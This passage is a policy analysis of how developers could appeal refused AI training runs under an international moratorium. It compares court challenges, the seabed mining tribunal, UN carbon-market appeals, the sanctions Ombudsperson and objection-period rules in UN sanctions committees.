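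The rulings concern different laws, so they do not strictly contradict each other. The bigger difference is how far the judges deferred to the government. Lin examined the evidence and motive behind the security rationale, while the D.C. majority accepted that the government had a real security concern. A developer contesting a refused training run would probably do better with proof that officials wanted to punish it than with proof that they had misjudged its model. Few developers will have proof of a motive to punish, because most regulators do not publicly disparage applicants.

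Both cases took at least five months, longer than many training runs, so the injunction helped Anthropic more than the final judgment could. But an injunction in a training case would be riskier, because it would let the run go ahead, and the developer would already have the model if the government later won. Judges would probably hesitate to grant one for that reason, even to a company with a good case.

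Asking an agency to reconsider can also complicate an appeal. In April Anthropic asked the Pentagon to withdraw the designation, and by June it had to argue that this request did not affect the appeals court's jurisdiction, according to MLex's *Anthropic says supply chain risk designation 'fit for decision' on appeal* (2026). A law on training permits should say whether a developer can ask the regulator to reconsider and sue at the same time.

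### Two proposals for faster remedies

In June, Anthropic published a policy framework that calls for governments to be able to block dangerous models and offers several options for preventing abuse of that power (Anthropic, 2026). One is to require the regulating agency to go to court for any penalty or ban. In an emergency the agency could act first, but its order would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it. Other options are expedited judicial review and a rule that the agency may act only on listed violations, including an independent evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own assessment. Anthropic has an interest in these limits because such an agency would regulate it, and it is already in court against the government.

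*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a new federal agency that would normally review models for 30 days before release. If someone reported an acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then issue a temporary order. It would have to get independent validation and publish or deliver a written determination within 30 days. Rasser, a vice president at the Special Competitive Studies Project and a former executive at two AI startups, is not arguing for a moratorium and mainly wants American AI to stay ahead of China's.

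| | Existing appeal to the Bureau of Industry and Security | Anthropic's options | Rasser's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposes the restriction | The bureau | A court, or the agency provisionally in an emergency | The new agency |
| Time limit | "A reasonable time" | A set period, length unspecified | 72 hours, then 30 days |
| If the time runs out | The restriction continues | The provisional order ends | The order lapses |
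| Access to a court | *Ultra vires* claims, with few exceptions | Expedited review | Review under a new statute |

Rasser argues that the agency could examine a frontier model in just 72 hours because it would only be checking a specific claim against tests it had already done. That seems reasonable for a jailbreak, if the agency has enough staff. The government's present AI testing centre has about 30 people. The 30-day limit would not have helped Anthropic much in June, because the shutdown lasted 18 days, but an early finding that the flaw was narrow might have led to a patch instead of a shutdown.

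Neither proposal transfers easily to a moratorium. Both assume that a developer may release its model unless the government justifies stopping it, so a lapsed order restores the developer's freedom. Under a moratorium, the training run is forbidden from the start, so the ban would still apply if a refusal lapsed. The law could instead treat a missed deadline as approval, but then an understaffed regulator might let through a dangerous run by accident. A safer rule would let the developer ask a court to order the regulator to decide by a certain date. The regulator would still decide whether to grant the exemption.

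Anthropic's safeguards also depend on evaluating an existing model, whereas a regulator deciding whether to allow a training run has only a plan to evaluate. Anthropic's framework covers only large companies that develop models using more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the MIRI ceiling. A hospital group seeking an exemption would need protections written for much smaller developers.

### Could a national court order a run that the treaty forbids?

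A national court could rule that a refusal was illegal under national law, but it could not grant the international permission the developer also needs. If an American judge ordered the US government to approve the Boston company's run, the American inspector might have to sign, but the MIRI draft also requires a Chinese signature, which no American judge can compel. For a run above 10^24 FLOP, the company would also need a carve-out from the Technical Body.

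In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that some treaties bind the United States internationally but need an act of Congress before American judges can apply them. Congress would probably pass a law to implement a moratorium, and a judge hearing a developer's challenge would start from that law. If it repeated the treaty's limits, a judge who ordered the government to permit a forbidden run would be ordering it to violate the statute.

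A conflict with the treaty is more likely if Congress leaves part of it out of the American law. Suppose the law omitted the treaty's separate limit on post-training. A court might then correctly rule that the hospital group could adapt its older model without a permit, and the United States would breach the treaty when the run began. A court could also strike down part of the law as unconstitutional. Either ruling would protect the hospital group from prosecution at home, but other governments could still treat the run as unauthorised and respond under the treaty. In international law, a state generally cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty.

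American judges would probably try to avoid this, given the deference on foreign affairs that Katsas describes. They could instead cancel an unlawful refusal and tell the regulator to decide again. If the government had refused to pass on the application, perhaps because it wanted to punish the company, a judge could order it to send the file to the Technical Body. That order would not breach any training limit, and the international body could still refuse. Drafters could make such an order easier to issue by requiring the government, in national law, to forward complete applications, because the judge would then be enforcing a statute rather than directing diplomacy.

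## Can a developer appeal directly to an international body?

A developer usually cannot appeal directly to an international body. Treaties bind states, and most international courts hear only states, so a developer would depend on its own government to object to a refusal. But governments have made a few exceptions. A company that fails to get a deep-sea mining contract can take the international regulator to court. Project developers in a UN carbon market can appeal against decisions by the body that runs it, and people under UN terrorism sanctions can ask an independent official to recommend removing them from the sanctions list.

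### When a company has to rely on its government

Suppose the Technical Body refuses an exemption to the company that wants to train a drug-design model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The company can ask its government to complain on its behalf, which lawyers call diplomatic protection, but the government can refuse. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the International Court of Justice held that a state alone decides whether to take up a company's claim, how far to pursue it and when to drop it. Belgium had sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a company incorporated in Canada. The court ruled that only Canada could claim for the company, and Canada had stopped pursuing the matter years earlier. AI developers often have investors, staff and data centres in several countries, so some of them could also find that the only government entitled to claim for them won't do so.

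Even a government willing to take up a developer's case may have no court that can hear it. Only states can be parties to cases at the International Court of Justice, so the United States could not sue the Technical Body there. National courts usually cannot hear the case either, because international organisations have immunity from lawsuits. American law is a partial exception. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a 1945 statute gives these organisations only the immunity that foreign governments have, which does not cover commercial activity. But refusing a training run is a regulatory act rather than a commercial one, and a moratorium treaty would probably grant fuller immunity anyway.

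Without that immunity, a developer could look for the most sympathetic judge in any member country, and a single ruling might allow a training run that the other members had agreed to prevent. But judges accept immunity more readily when the organisation offers some other remedy. The European Court of Human Rights treated this as an important factor in *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), a dispute about employment at the European Space Agency. An appeal panel might therefore help keep national courts from interfering with the reviewing body.

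### A court for seabed miners

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company needs a sponsoring member state and a contract from the International Seabed Authority to explore or mine the seabed beyond national waters. If the Authority refuses the contract, Article 187 lets the company itself bring a case to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, an eleven-judge body at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg. The ITLOS guide lists refusals among the disputes that a prospective contractor can bring. The company must have promised to obey the Authority's rules and paid the application fee. The Convention sets no filing deadline, but the two sides must first exchange views on how to settle the dispute.

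Article 189 bars the judges from reviewing how the Authority uses its discretion, replacing its judgment with their own or striking down its rules. They can decide whether the Authority exceeded or misused its powers, or broke the Convention or a contract, when it applied its rules to one company. They can then award damages or another remedy, and member states must enforce the ruling as they would one from their own highest court. If the Authority rejected a company's environmental plan as too weak, for example, the judges could not declare the plan good enough, but they could find that the Authority had skipped a step its own rules required. The Authority would then presumably have to decide again.

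No company has yet challenged the refusal of a contract before the Chamber. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Statement in Response* (2026), the first contentious cases against the Authority under this part of the Convention came in June 2026 and concerned an inquiry into companies that already had contracts.

Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining both belong to The Metals Company, a Canadian mining firm. The Authority opened its inquiry in July 2025 because another of the firm's subsidiaries had applied for American permits to mine many of the same areas, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). In March 2026 the Authority sent NORI three questions, including whether it had helped anyone appropriate seabed resources outside the treaty system. NORI asked what the questions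 were based on and what procedure would follow. The chair of the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission replied that the commission was not in session and that she could not answer for it alone.

NORI sued on 5 June. According to a hearing transcript from ITLOS (2026), the Authority argued that Article 189 barred the case because its discretionary decisions "are not subject to review by this Chamber". The judges unanimously rejected that argument on 18 July in an order, ITLOS's *Case concerning an inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026). They agreed that they could not decide whether NORI had broken its contract or deserved an extension, but held that the Authority has no discretion to ignore due process. They also found that money might not make up for denying it, because a company has to be heard while officials are still making the decision.

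NORI had asked the judges to suspend the inquiry. They did not, but they ordered the Authority to explain its questions and procedure and to give NORI a reasonable time to answer. The order is provisional, pending the final judgment. Hong (2026) writes in *Before Exploitation Begins* that Article 189 bars judges from substituting their own discretion for the Authority's but does not bar them from scrutinizing its procedure.

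The order took 43 days from filing, which is fast for an international court. A similar order could help the Boston company discussed earlier, whose application stalled because a Chinese inspector withheld a signature and didn't have to say why. A panel with the Chamber's powers could make the inspector explain, provided the treaty required due process. The Chamber relied heavily on an instruction from the Authority's own Council, which had told the commission to ensure "due process, transparency and fairness at every stage". Drafters of a moratorium could easily copy that wording.

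The lawsuit also put NORI's contract at risk. The contract was due to expire on 22 July, and the Authority was considering an extension. On 29 June the Chamber's president told both sides to avoid any step that might undermine a later order. The Authority interpreted this so broadly that it advised the commission to stop work on the extension too, and NORI had to ask the judges to confirm that the extension could go ahead. The commission resumed work in time, but a developer with a short booking for chips could easily lose it while a similar misunderstanding was resolved.

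A sponsoring state can also take part in these proceedings. The Authority tried to keep Nauru out of the first stage, but the judges let it speak for 30 minutes. A moratorium could likewise let the developer file and its government take part. The government would keep some control, as a sponsoring state does, because a seabed contractor that loses its sponsor must find another or lose its contract.

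### The Metals Company's American permits

The United States never joined the Convention and has had its own seabed mining law since 1980. In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to facilitate mining under that law, including in international waters, and The Metals Company soon announced that it would pursue commercial mining through its American subsidiary, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). The subsidiary applied to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

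NOAA has since certified an exploration application from the subsidiary, a step towards a licence. Conservation groups sued on 30 September 2026, complaining that the agency had published none of the relevant documents, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). In November the company expected NOAA's next decision by mid-December. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) describes this as a decision on the licence and mining permit, while Hupp (2026), in *TMC the metals (NASDAQ:TMC) Announces Quarterly Earnings Results, Hits Expectations*, describes it as a decision on certification.

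The Metals Company wanted to start mining, and the Authority had not refused it anything but was still writing the rules for commercial mining, which it began in 2014. In July 2026 the Authority's Council again failed to finish them and postponed talks until March 2027, Mongabay reported. A right to appeal against refusals doesn't help a company that is still waiting for rules to apply under. The same could happen under the MIRI draft, which leaves "safety evaluation" undefined. If the Technical Body spent years on a definition, a laboratory could be stuck without ever receiving a refusal. A treaty could address this by letting developers appeal if there is no decision by a fixed date.

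On 20 July, two days after the Chamber's order, the Authority's Council extended NORI's contract by five years, which kept the company in the international system (International Seabed Authority, 2026). According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026), many Council members stressed that the extension and the inquiry were separate procedures. Louisa Casson of Greenpeace International said the extension set a "dangerous precedent", according to Mongabay. Other contractors would probably try the same thing if they could find a government to help them.

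If members of an AI moratorium could respond to a large unauthorised training run with sanctions or force, as in the MIRI draft, the threat would deter developers from moving to a small country outside the agreement. It would be a much weaker deterrent if the United States or China offered them a rival permit. A fair appeal process would give developers one less grievance to take to those governments, but they would still have commercial reasons to leave.

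### Appeals in the UN carbon market

The Clean Development Mechanism, created under the Kyoto Protocol, let projects in developing countries earn tradable credits for cutting emissions. Its Executive Board decided which projects qualified, and a company whose project it rejected had no appeal body to turn to. Governments worked on an appeal procedure but never adopted one, as UNFCCC, the UN climate body, acknowledges in a later paper. One obstacle was disagreement over whether to let outsiders contest approvals or only let project developers contest rejections. Negotiators of an AI treaty could easily get stuck on the same question. If they cannot agree on challenges by outsiders, they might do better to settle developers' appeals first.

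The Article 6.4 mechanism, the successor scheme under the Paris Agreement, has had a right of appeal in its basic rules since 2021. Under those rules, quoted in UNFCCC's *Appeals and Grievances*, "stakeholders, activity participants and participating Parties may appeal decisions of the Supervisory Body", which runs the mechanism. Activity participants are the companies and others behind a project, and they do not need a government to file for them. People with a complaint about a project can also ask for an independent grievance process.

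The Supervisory Body adopted the detailed procedure on 2 May 2024 after a final discussion of who could use it and for what (Arens, 2024, *Article 6.4 Mechanism Supervisory Body Eleventh Meeting*). It dropped fees for people making complaints (Manuell, 2024, *Article 6 Supervisory Body agrees on grievance mechanism procedure in “significant” milestone*), which makes access fairer but frivolous complaints cheaper. Before adopting the procedure, the body had asked for options for limiting vexatious appeals (UNFCCC).

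Two ideas from the drafting would suit training exemptions. The first is to let anyone comment on general rules before they are approved. The Supervisory Body does this with draft methods for calculating emission cuts, so the drafters expected very few appeals about methods, according to a UNFCCC paper. The Technical Body could take comments on its list of approved training techniques and reserve appeals for individual runs. The second idea, in UNFCCC's *Draft Procedure*, was to extend the grounds of appeal to decisions based on wrong information. A developer could then get a plain factual mistake corrected without asking an appeal panel to make its own forecast.

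### Kadi and the sanctions Ombudsperson

In October 2001 a UN Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to al-Qaeda. The European Union froze his assets, as the UN required. Kadi could not see the evidence and had no independent body at the UN to appeal to, so he sued the EU. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to him, because he had been unable to defend himself and no court had been able to check the case against him. The court ruled only on the EU's regulation, not on the Security Council's decision. It kept the freeze in place for three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

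The EU sent Kadi a summary of the UN's reasons and listed him again. EU judges annulled the second listing too, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in July 2013. The 2008 judgment had already shown that European governments could not obey both the Security Council and their own courts if the courts kept annulling listings. Partly in response, the Security Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson in December 2009.

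Anyone on the list of people and groups linked to Islamic State or al-Qaeda can petition the Ombudsperson directly at any time. The Ombudsperson normally spends four months gathering information from governments, then two months questioning the petitioner and writing a report, and can extend both stages. The report goes to the sanctions committee, which has the same fifteen members as the Security Council. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the case unless all fifteen members agree to keep them. This rule, called reverse consensus, dates from 2011. A member that objects can also ask the Security Council to decide.

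The United Nations (2021) reported that the process had produced decisions in 88 cases and that 65 petitioners had succeeded. The United Nations (2024) later counted 102 cases, with 71 requests granted and 31 denied. The overall success rate is about 70%, but only six of the 14 petitions decided between the two reports succeeded. Fourteen cases are too few to show that the process has become stricter, and the easier cases may have come first.

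The Ombudsperson asks whether current information justifies keeping someone on the list, so a person who has cut ties with a group can win even if the original listing was correct. The UN removed Kadi from its list in October 2012 after an Ombudsperson review. People on other UN sanctions lists have only a weaker procedure, which has no equivalent rule for putting a recommendation into effect.

Even for those who can use it, the Ombudsperson is not a court. The European judges said in 2013 that the UN process still did not guarantee effective judicial protection. The process also depends heavily on one person. When the Ombudsperson left in August 2017, the post stayed empty until the following July. An AI appeal panel would need deputies, because a year's delay could cost a developer far more than its application fee. Even with deputies, the panel would probably have to work faster than the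 Ombudsperson, whose normal timetable is longer than many training runs.

### Evidence the developer cannot see

The evidence against someone on a sanctions list often comes from intelligence agencies, which do not want the person to learn their sources. Some governments have agreed to show such material to the Ombudsperson in confidence. The Ombudsperson can then question the petitioner about its substance in an interview, as far as the government allows, and check the answers against it. The petitioner gets reasons at the end, with the confidential parts left out. If a government shares nothing, the Ombudsperson must work without its evidence, which gives the government some incentive to share it.

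In the 2013 Kadi ruling, the EU judges wanted to see the evidence themselves. They said that a court must examine whether secrecy is necessary and, if it is, whether a summary would be enough for the person to respond. If the authorities withhold their evidence, the court decides on what it has. The EU lost partly because the UN had given it little more than a summary of allegations, and it could not back them up.

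Suppose China refuses the Boston company because its spies have heard that the company's engineers plan to turn the scan reader into a general-purpose model. China would not tell the company how it knows, and it would be unlikely to tell a panel with an American member. It might tell one trusted person from a third country, who could question the engineers and report to the panel. That is roughly the Ombudsperson's role. But the national security stakes may be higher with AI, and the two governments would find it hard to agree on who that person should be.

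An AI panel would also have to protect the developer's secrets, since it would need the training code and data to judge an appeal properly. The reasons for a refusal would sometimes be dangerous to share. If the reviewing body explained which combination of data and training method it expected to produce broad abilities, the refusal letter would help anyone who wanted to build such a model. The panel could read the full reasons and give the developer a shorter version, but the developer could then miss an error it would have spotted in the full version.

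### How closely should an AI appeal panel look?

These bodies review decisions with different degrees of freedom. Applied to the refusal of the drug-design model, their approaches would look something like this:

| | Seabed Disputes Chamber | EU judges in the 2013 Kadi ruling | Sanctions Ombudsperson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the AI panel | Did the reviewing body obey its rules and give the company a fair hearing? | Does solid evidence support at least one reason for the refusal? | On everything known today, should the refusal stand? |
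| What the company gains if it wins | An explanation, a new hearing or damages | The refusal falls, though the reviewing body may try again with better evidence | Permission, unless the members unanimously object |
| Main weakness | The same officials may refuse again | A forecast is hard to support or disprove with evidence | A second group of experts has to make the same uncertain forecast |

A fresh technical judgment is most attractive when the original decision-makers are biased. Under the MIRI draft, they would be inspectors working for rival governments, so a developer would have reason to worry about bias. Review for legal error could make a hostile inspector write better reasons without reducing the inspector's hostility.

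Applicants appeal only against refusals, so a fresh judgment on appeal gives every refused developer a second chance at approval, including those whose runs are dangerous. As an invented example, suppose the reviewing body wrongly approves 10% of dangerous runs and wrongly refuses 30% of safe ones. An appeal panel with the same error rates, making independent mistakes, would cut wrongful refusals of safe runs from 30% to 9%. But it would also approve a tenth of the 90% of dangerous runs that the reviewing body had stopped, raising wrongful approvals from 10% to 19%. In practice, two groups of experts would often make the same mistakes, which would shrink both effects. Whether the trade is worth making depends on how much worse a wrongful approval is than a wrongful refusal. Someone who shares MIRI's view of the danger would surely reject it, at least for large runs of general-purpose models.

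Requiring the appeal panel to be unanimous before it approves a run would reduce the second problem. A simpler option is to let the panel correct legal and factual errors but leave the forecast to the reviewing body. If the officials believed that 60% of the drug model's training data was ordinary web text, when the true figure was 6%, the panel could establish this from the files without predicting what the model would be able to do. It could then cancel the refusal and order a new decision within, say, three weeks. This seems the best starting point for a moratorium, because it would catch the clearest mistakes without letting a developer seek a more optimistic forecast from the panel. It would do little for a company whose only complaint was that the officials had been too cautious.

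If the appeal panel sent a case back, different staff should make the new decision. In a seabed precedent, the Chamber quoted an earlier report by the Authority's secretary-general, who warned of "an inherent conflict of interest" when one body both approves contracts and enforces them. The Technical Body would have both jobs under the MIRI draft.

Reverse consensus would be harder to adopt. In a sanctions committee of fifteen, it prevents a single member from keeping a person on the list. In an Executive Council of only the United States and China, it would let a panel approve an American run over China's objection whenever the United States agreed with the panel. China is unlikely to accept that, and the United States is unlikely to accept the same for Chinese runs. A mistaken approval would also be harder to undo than a mistaken delisting, because a model can't be reliably recovered once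 copies exist, whereas the UN can put a person back on its list, though some of the money may be gone by then.

The two governments might accept reverse consensus for a more limited decision, the panel's order to reconsider a refusal. The order would stand unless both governments rejected it, and each would keep its veto over the final approval. Either government could still block the Boston company, but it would have to answer the panel's findings first.

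## How do objection periods work, and what does silence mean?

An objection period gives states a fixed time to oppose an exemption before it takes effect. If no state objects, the exemption usually goes through without a meeting. This saves time and gives the developer a date on which permission becomes final. The MIRI draft sets no such date for carve-outs. How well the procedure works depends heavily on how many states must object to stop a proposal and whether a single state can ask for more time. UN sanctions committees have used objection periods for decades, and some of their exemptions have passed in days while others have taken most of a year.

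### The procedure in a sanctions committee

The UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* (2023) set out the procedure for the committee on Islamic State and al-Qaeda, the one whose listings the Ombudsperson reviews. A written proposal normally goes through these steps:

1. The chair circulates the proposed decision to all fifteen members.
2. Members have five full working days to object. In exceptional circumstances the chair can shorten or lengthen this period.
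3. If nobody objects, the proposal passes.
4. If a member objects, the proposal fails unless the chair can bring about an agreement. A member can also take the matter to the Security Council.
5. A member that wants more time can place a hold and give its reasons. The proposal is then pending, and other members can add their own holds.
6. After three months, the member with the hold reports on its progress. It can also ask the committee to get more information from the states concerned.
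7. Six months after the original deadline, the proposal passes unless a member has objected. The committee can allow up to three more months in extraordinary circumstances.

A member can turn its hold into an objection at any time before the time limit in the last step, so the limit never forces an exemption on an unwilling government. It does force that government to either refuse openly or give way. Extra holds do not restart the time limit, and a hold lapses when the member that placed it leaves the Council. The general rule on written decisions requires reasons for a hold but not for an objection, which is odd because an objection does more harm to the applicant.

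The committee can also exempt people on its list from parts of the sanctions, for example by letting a government release frozen money for rent. Silence means different things for different requests:

| Request | Time to decide | What it takes to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Basic expenses, such as food, rent and medicine | 3 working days | Passes unless all fifteen members oppose it |
| Extraordinary expenses | 5 working days | All fifteen members must agree |
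| Travel by a listed person | 10 days | No objection, and the agreement of the transit and destination states |
| Release of assets frozen because of Osama bin Laden's listing | 30 days | No objection |

The committee makes approval easiest where a mistake would do the least harm. Someone who wrongly gets a month's rent can do little harm with it, so one suspicious government cannot block the payment. A moratorium could do the same, with a lenient rule for small training runs of a familiar kind and a strict one for runs far above the ceiling.

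### Seventeen aid projects for North Korea

The North Korea committee has similar rules. It normally allows five working days for objections and six months for a hold, with a possible three-month extension, according to Security Council Report's *Fact Sheet on the 1718 Democratic People’s Republic of Korea Sanctions Committee*. In February 2026 the committee unanimously exempted 17 aid projects that had been pending since the first half of 2025, according to a diplomatic source cited in Kim (2026), *UN Security Council to exempt sanctions on humanitarian aid for North Korea*. The groups behind the projects included UNICEF, the World Health Organization and several charities.

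All 17 projects had received exemptions before and needed only extensions, according to Asia Business Daily's *UN Grants Sanctions Exemptions for Some Projects on North Korea*. They waited about nine months, apparently because the United States was opposed. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Alexander Alimov, later said that Washington had lifted its hold, in RIA Novosti's *МИД приветствовал снятие блока США на ряд проектов по гумсодействию КНДР* (2026). An exemption from this committee normally lasts nine months, so the aid groups waited about as long as an extension would normally last. A developer whose training run overran its permit could face the same delay, with the chips already booked and the model half trained.

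China and Russia have used the procedure too. In December 2025 the United States proposed sanctions on seven ships, and the two countries seem to have placed a hold until mid-June, according to Security Council Report's *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). That is almost exactly the six months the rules allow. Governments may take all the time they are allowed, in which case drafters should expect a hold to last the maximum length.

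### Iraq's contracts

The Iraq sanctions committee handled far more requests. The Security Council banned most trade with Iraq after its invasion of Kuwait in 1990. From December 1996, the oil-for-food programme let Iraq sell oil and spend the proceeds on civilian goods, but for the first three years the committee reviewed every contract. Members had two days to object to contracts for food and medicine and seven days for other supplies. Although the Security Council does not need unanimity, the committee had chosen at the start to decide everything by consensus, so any one of its fifteen members could stop a contract.

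UN News' *Iraq* reported that contracts on hold were worth about $3.7 billion by May 2001. In one week that month, the committee released 24 contracts worth $42 million and put another 24, worth $238 million, on hold. In January 2002, the head of the UN's Iraq programme, Benon Sevan, complained of an unprecedented surge that had taken the total above $5 billion, according to Barrow (2002), in *UN Concern at Blocked Iraq Deals*. The backlog was still $5.08 billion in August 2002, and the UN had approved contracts worth $36.2 billion since the programme began, according to the United Nations' *Weekly Update* (2002), so about one dollar was on hold for every seven approved.

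*Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), found that the United States had placed about 90% of these holds. The United States also reviewed contracts more thoroughly than any other member, with around 60 officials checking whether Iraq could use the goods for weapons. One hold covered $34 million of water trucks because reviewers wanted to know what the trucks were made of and how much weight they could carry. Another covered oil-well equipment that included detonators. A third covered equipment for making farm tyres, along with insecticides containing chemicals with possible military uses.

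These worries had some basis, since Iraq had built chemical weapons, misled weapons inspectors, and admitted none since 1998. But members could hold almost anything outside a list of preapproved humanitarian goods, and one suspect item held up the whole contract. The UN's Iraq office said the usual reasons for a hold were possible military use and missing technical specifications. Better paperwork would have prevented some of the holds over missing specifications.

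### The Goods Review List

In May 2002, Security Council Resolution 1409 reversed the default for Iraq's imports. Until then, Iraq could import only what the Council or its committee had permitted. Under the new rules, it could import any civilian goods not on a Goods Review List of items with possible military uses. Weapons inspectors and nuclear experts checked each contract against the list, and only the listed items went to the committee. The UN could approve the rest of the contract in the meantime.

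The change also allowed a test of the old holds, because the experts reviewed most of them again. The UN Security Council's *Annual report of the Security Council Committee established by resolution 661 (1990)* (2003) counts 2,202 applications on hold in late June 2002, worth over $5.4 billion. By the end of the year the experts had reassessed 1,860 of them. They found no listed items in 969 (52%), and the UN approved those. The goods included medicines, generators and water-treatment equipment.

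The result suggests that an open-ended power to delay had held up a lot of ordinary goods, but it doesn't show that half the holds were mistakes. The United States and Russia had bargained over the new list, so an item could have been left off as part of the bargain rather than because it was harmless. The approved applications were also smaller than average, making up 52% of the number but only 34% of the value.

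The list did not end delays either. In August the UN expected that no contracts would be on hold once the experts had reviewed the backlog, but at the end of the year the experts still had questions about 753 of the old applications, worth almost $2.6 billion. Those applications were no longer waiting for a government, but the suppliers still lacked approval. A moratorium that shifted decisions from states to the Technical Body would need a deadline for the Technical Body's questions too.

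### A standing exemption for humanitarian aid

Even a fast procedure is a burden if nearly every request is approved. Aid groups complained for years that UN asset freezes made it legally risky to pay a local supplier or tax office that might have links to someone on a sanctions list. Lewis, Kapoor and Modirzadeh (2024), in *Resolution 2664 (2022) and Counterterrorism Measures*, say the freezes made it harder for aid groups to reach people, raise money and operate.

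In December 2022 the Security Council responded with Resolution 2664, which permits payments, goods and services necessary for humanitarian aid or that support basic human needs, despite the asset freezes. UN agencies and certain other aid organisations can rely on it without applying to a committee. Fourteen of the fifteen Council members voted for it, and 53 countries sponsored it, according to The Global Observatory's *Milestone in the Security Council* (2022). According to Lawfare's *The U.N. Security Council Adopts a Standing Humanitarian “Carve-Out”*, the resolution covered twelve of the thirteen sanctions regimes that then froze assets, and Afghanistan already had its own version. The Council at first agreed to only a two-year trial for the sanctions on Islamic State and al-Qaeda.

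The resolution replaced the earlier case-by-case arrangements only for the asset freeze, although the Global Observatory says it replaced all of them, including North Korea's. The UN also bans whole categories of exports to North Korea, and an aid group that wants to send a banned item still has to apply for an exemption, as the 2023 update to the UN Security Council's *Implementation Assistance Notice No. 7* (2018) explains. That is how 17 aid projects could still be held up in 2025.

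A moratorium could also have standing exemptions. Small safety experiments are the most obvious candidates, because an alignment laboratory might run dozens a month and otherwise have to wait a week for each. But Resolution 2664 relies largely on who is acting and why, and that test would be weaker for AI training because it is easier to misuse the label "safety research" than to fake a food delivery. A dangerous model would also do more harm than a diverted aid payment. A standing exemption for training would therefore need a fixed ceiling in FLOP, and probably an expiry date so that states would have to review it.

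### Approval unless enough members object

One member can usually stop a proposal in a sanctions committee, but stopping a company's plan of work under the international seabed regime is much harder. Under the 1994 agreement that revised the seabed rules, the International Seabed Authority's Legal and Technical Commission first examines the plan. If the commission recommends approval, the Authority's 36-member Council can reject the plan only by a two-thirds majority of those voting, including a majority in each of four groups of states. If the Council does not decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

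Three of those groups have only four members each, so two states in one of them could save a plan that the other 34 Council members wanted to reject. This gives companies a lot of certainty, but it also makes the commission's recommendation almost final. If the commission does not recommend a plan, the plan is no longer approved by default, and the Council has to vote for it.

The Clean Development Mechanism, the UN carbon market described earlier, was somewhere in between. Under its original rules, an independent auditor first checked a project. Registration became final eight weeks after the Executive Board received the request for registration, unless a government involved in the project or at least three of the Board's ten members asked for a review. The review was limited to the requirements the auditor had checked, and the Board had to finish it by its second meeting after the request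 for review. Three members could therefore force a review but could not reject the project by themselves.

### How often would a proposal get through?

Some simple arithmetic shows how much these thresholds matter. Imagine a committee of fifteen in which each member independently has a 5% chance of objecting to any proposal. Each stays silent 95% of the time, so the chance that all fifteen stay silent is 0.95 multiplied by itself fifteen times, or 46%. If each has a 10% chance of objecting, only 21% of proposals get through untouched. The results are very different if it takes more than one objection to stop a proposal:

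| Objections needed to stop a proposal | Passes if each member objects 5% of the time | 10% of the time | 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of fifteen | 46% | 21% | Less than 0.01% |
| Three of fifteen | 96% | 82% | 0.4% |
| Ten of fifteen (two-thirds) | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 85% |

Suppose at least ten of fifteen members must object to block a proposal. If each member has a 10% chance of objecting, the chance of a block is about one in five million. Even if each member is as likely to object as not, 85% of proposals survive. That is a poor safeguard if the proposals are dangerous training runs. But a rule that lets any one member block a proposal would stop more than half of them, even if each member opposed only one in twenty.

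By the same calculation, fewer proposals would pass if the MIRI draft's Executive Council were larger. With only the United States and China as members, each objecting to 10% of proposals, 81% would pass. If thirteen more countries joined with the same veto and objected at the same rate, 21% would pass.

Governments do not object independently of one another, and some object far more than others. Outside the oil-for-food programme, the Iraq committee handled 8,898 applications under its no-objection procedure in 2002 and approved 43% of them. That approval rate could result from fifteen members each opposing 5.4% of applications at random, or from one member opposing 57% and the others none. Since the United States placed about 90% of the holds in the oil-for-food programme, the second explanation is probably closer to the truth. Adding members who rarely object would have made little difference,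 while a change in US policy could have cleared most of the backlog.

Allies also tend to act together. Suppose the fifteen members formed three blocs of five, and each bloc objected as a unit 10% of the time. Under a one-objection rule, 73% of proposals would pass, instead of 21% if members decided independently, because there would be only three separate decisions. Under a rule requiring two-thirds to reject, any two blocs could supply the ten votes, and proposals would be rejected about 3% of the time instead of once in five million.

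The model also treats objections as random. A good procedure would produce more objections when a run is dangerous, but whether it does depends on what the members know about the run.

### An objection period for training runs

A deadline for vetoes would benefit the Chinese carmaker from the earlier example, which wants an exemption for a driving model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The United States and China would each keep the veto they have under the MIRI draft and would lose only the option of using it after the deadline. If evidence of cheating appeared later, they would need a separate procedure to revoke the exemption.

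Silence should count as consent only after the Technical Body has examined the run and recommended it. The seabed and carbon-market rules both require an expert check first. Without one, a dangerous run could pass because no government had read the file. Few states could assign 60 officials to review applications, as the United States did for Iraq, and a small country's silence would often mean only that it lacked the specialists to review the file. An expert check also addresses the earlier concern that an understaffed regulator could approve a run by missing its own deadline, because the objection deadline would apply to the states, not the experts.

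An objection period of about 30 days seems reasonable for a training run above the 10^24 ceiling, with perhaps ten days for a repeat of a run the Council has already allowed. Five working days may be enough to read a list of medical supplies, but it is too short to review training code and a large dataset. The Clean Development Mechanism's eight weeks would double the time needed for a two-month run. The period should start only when the file is complete. The Islamic State and al-Qaeda sanctions committee similarly does not decide requests for expenses until it has the information it needs.

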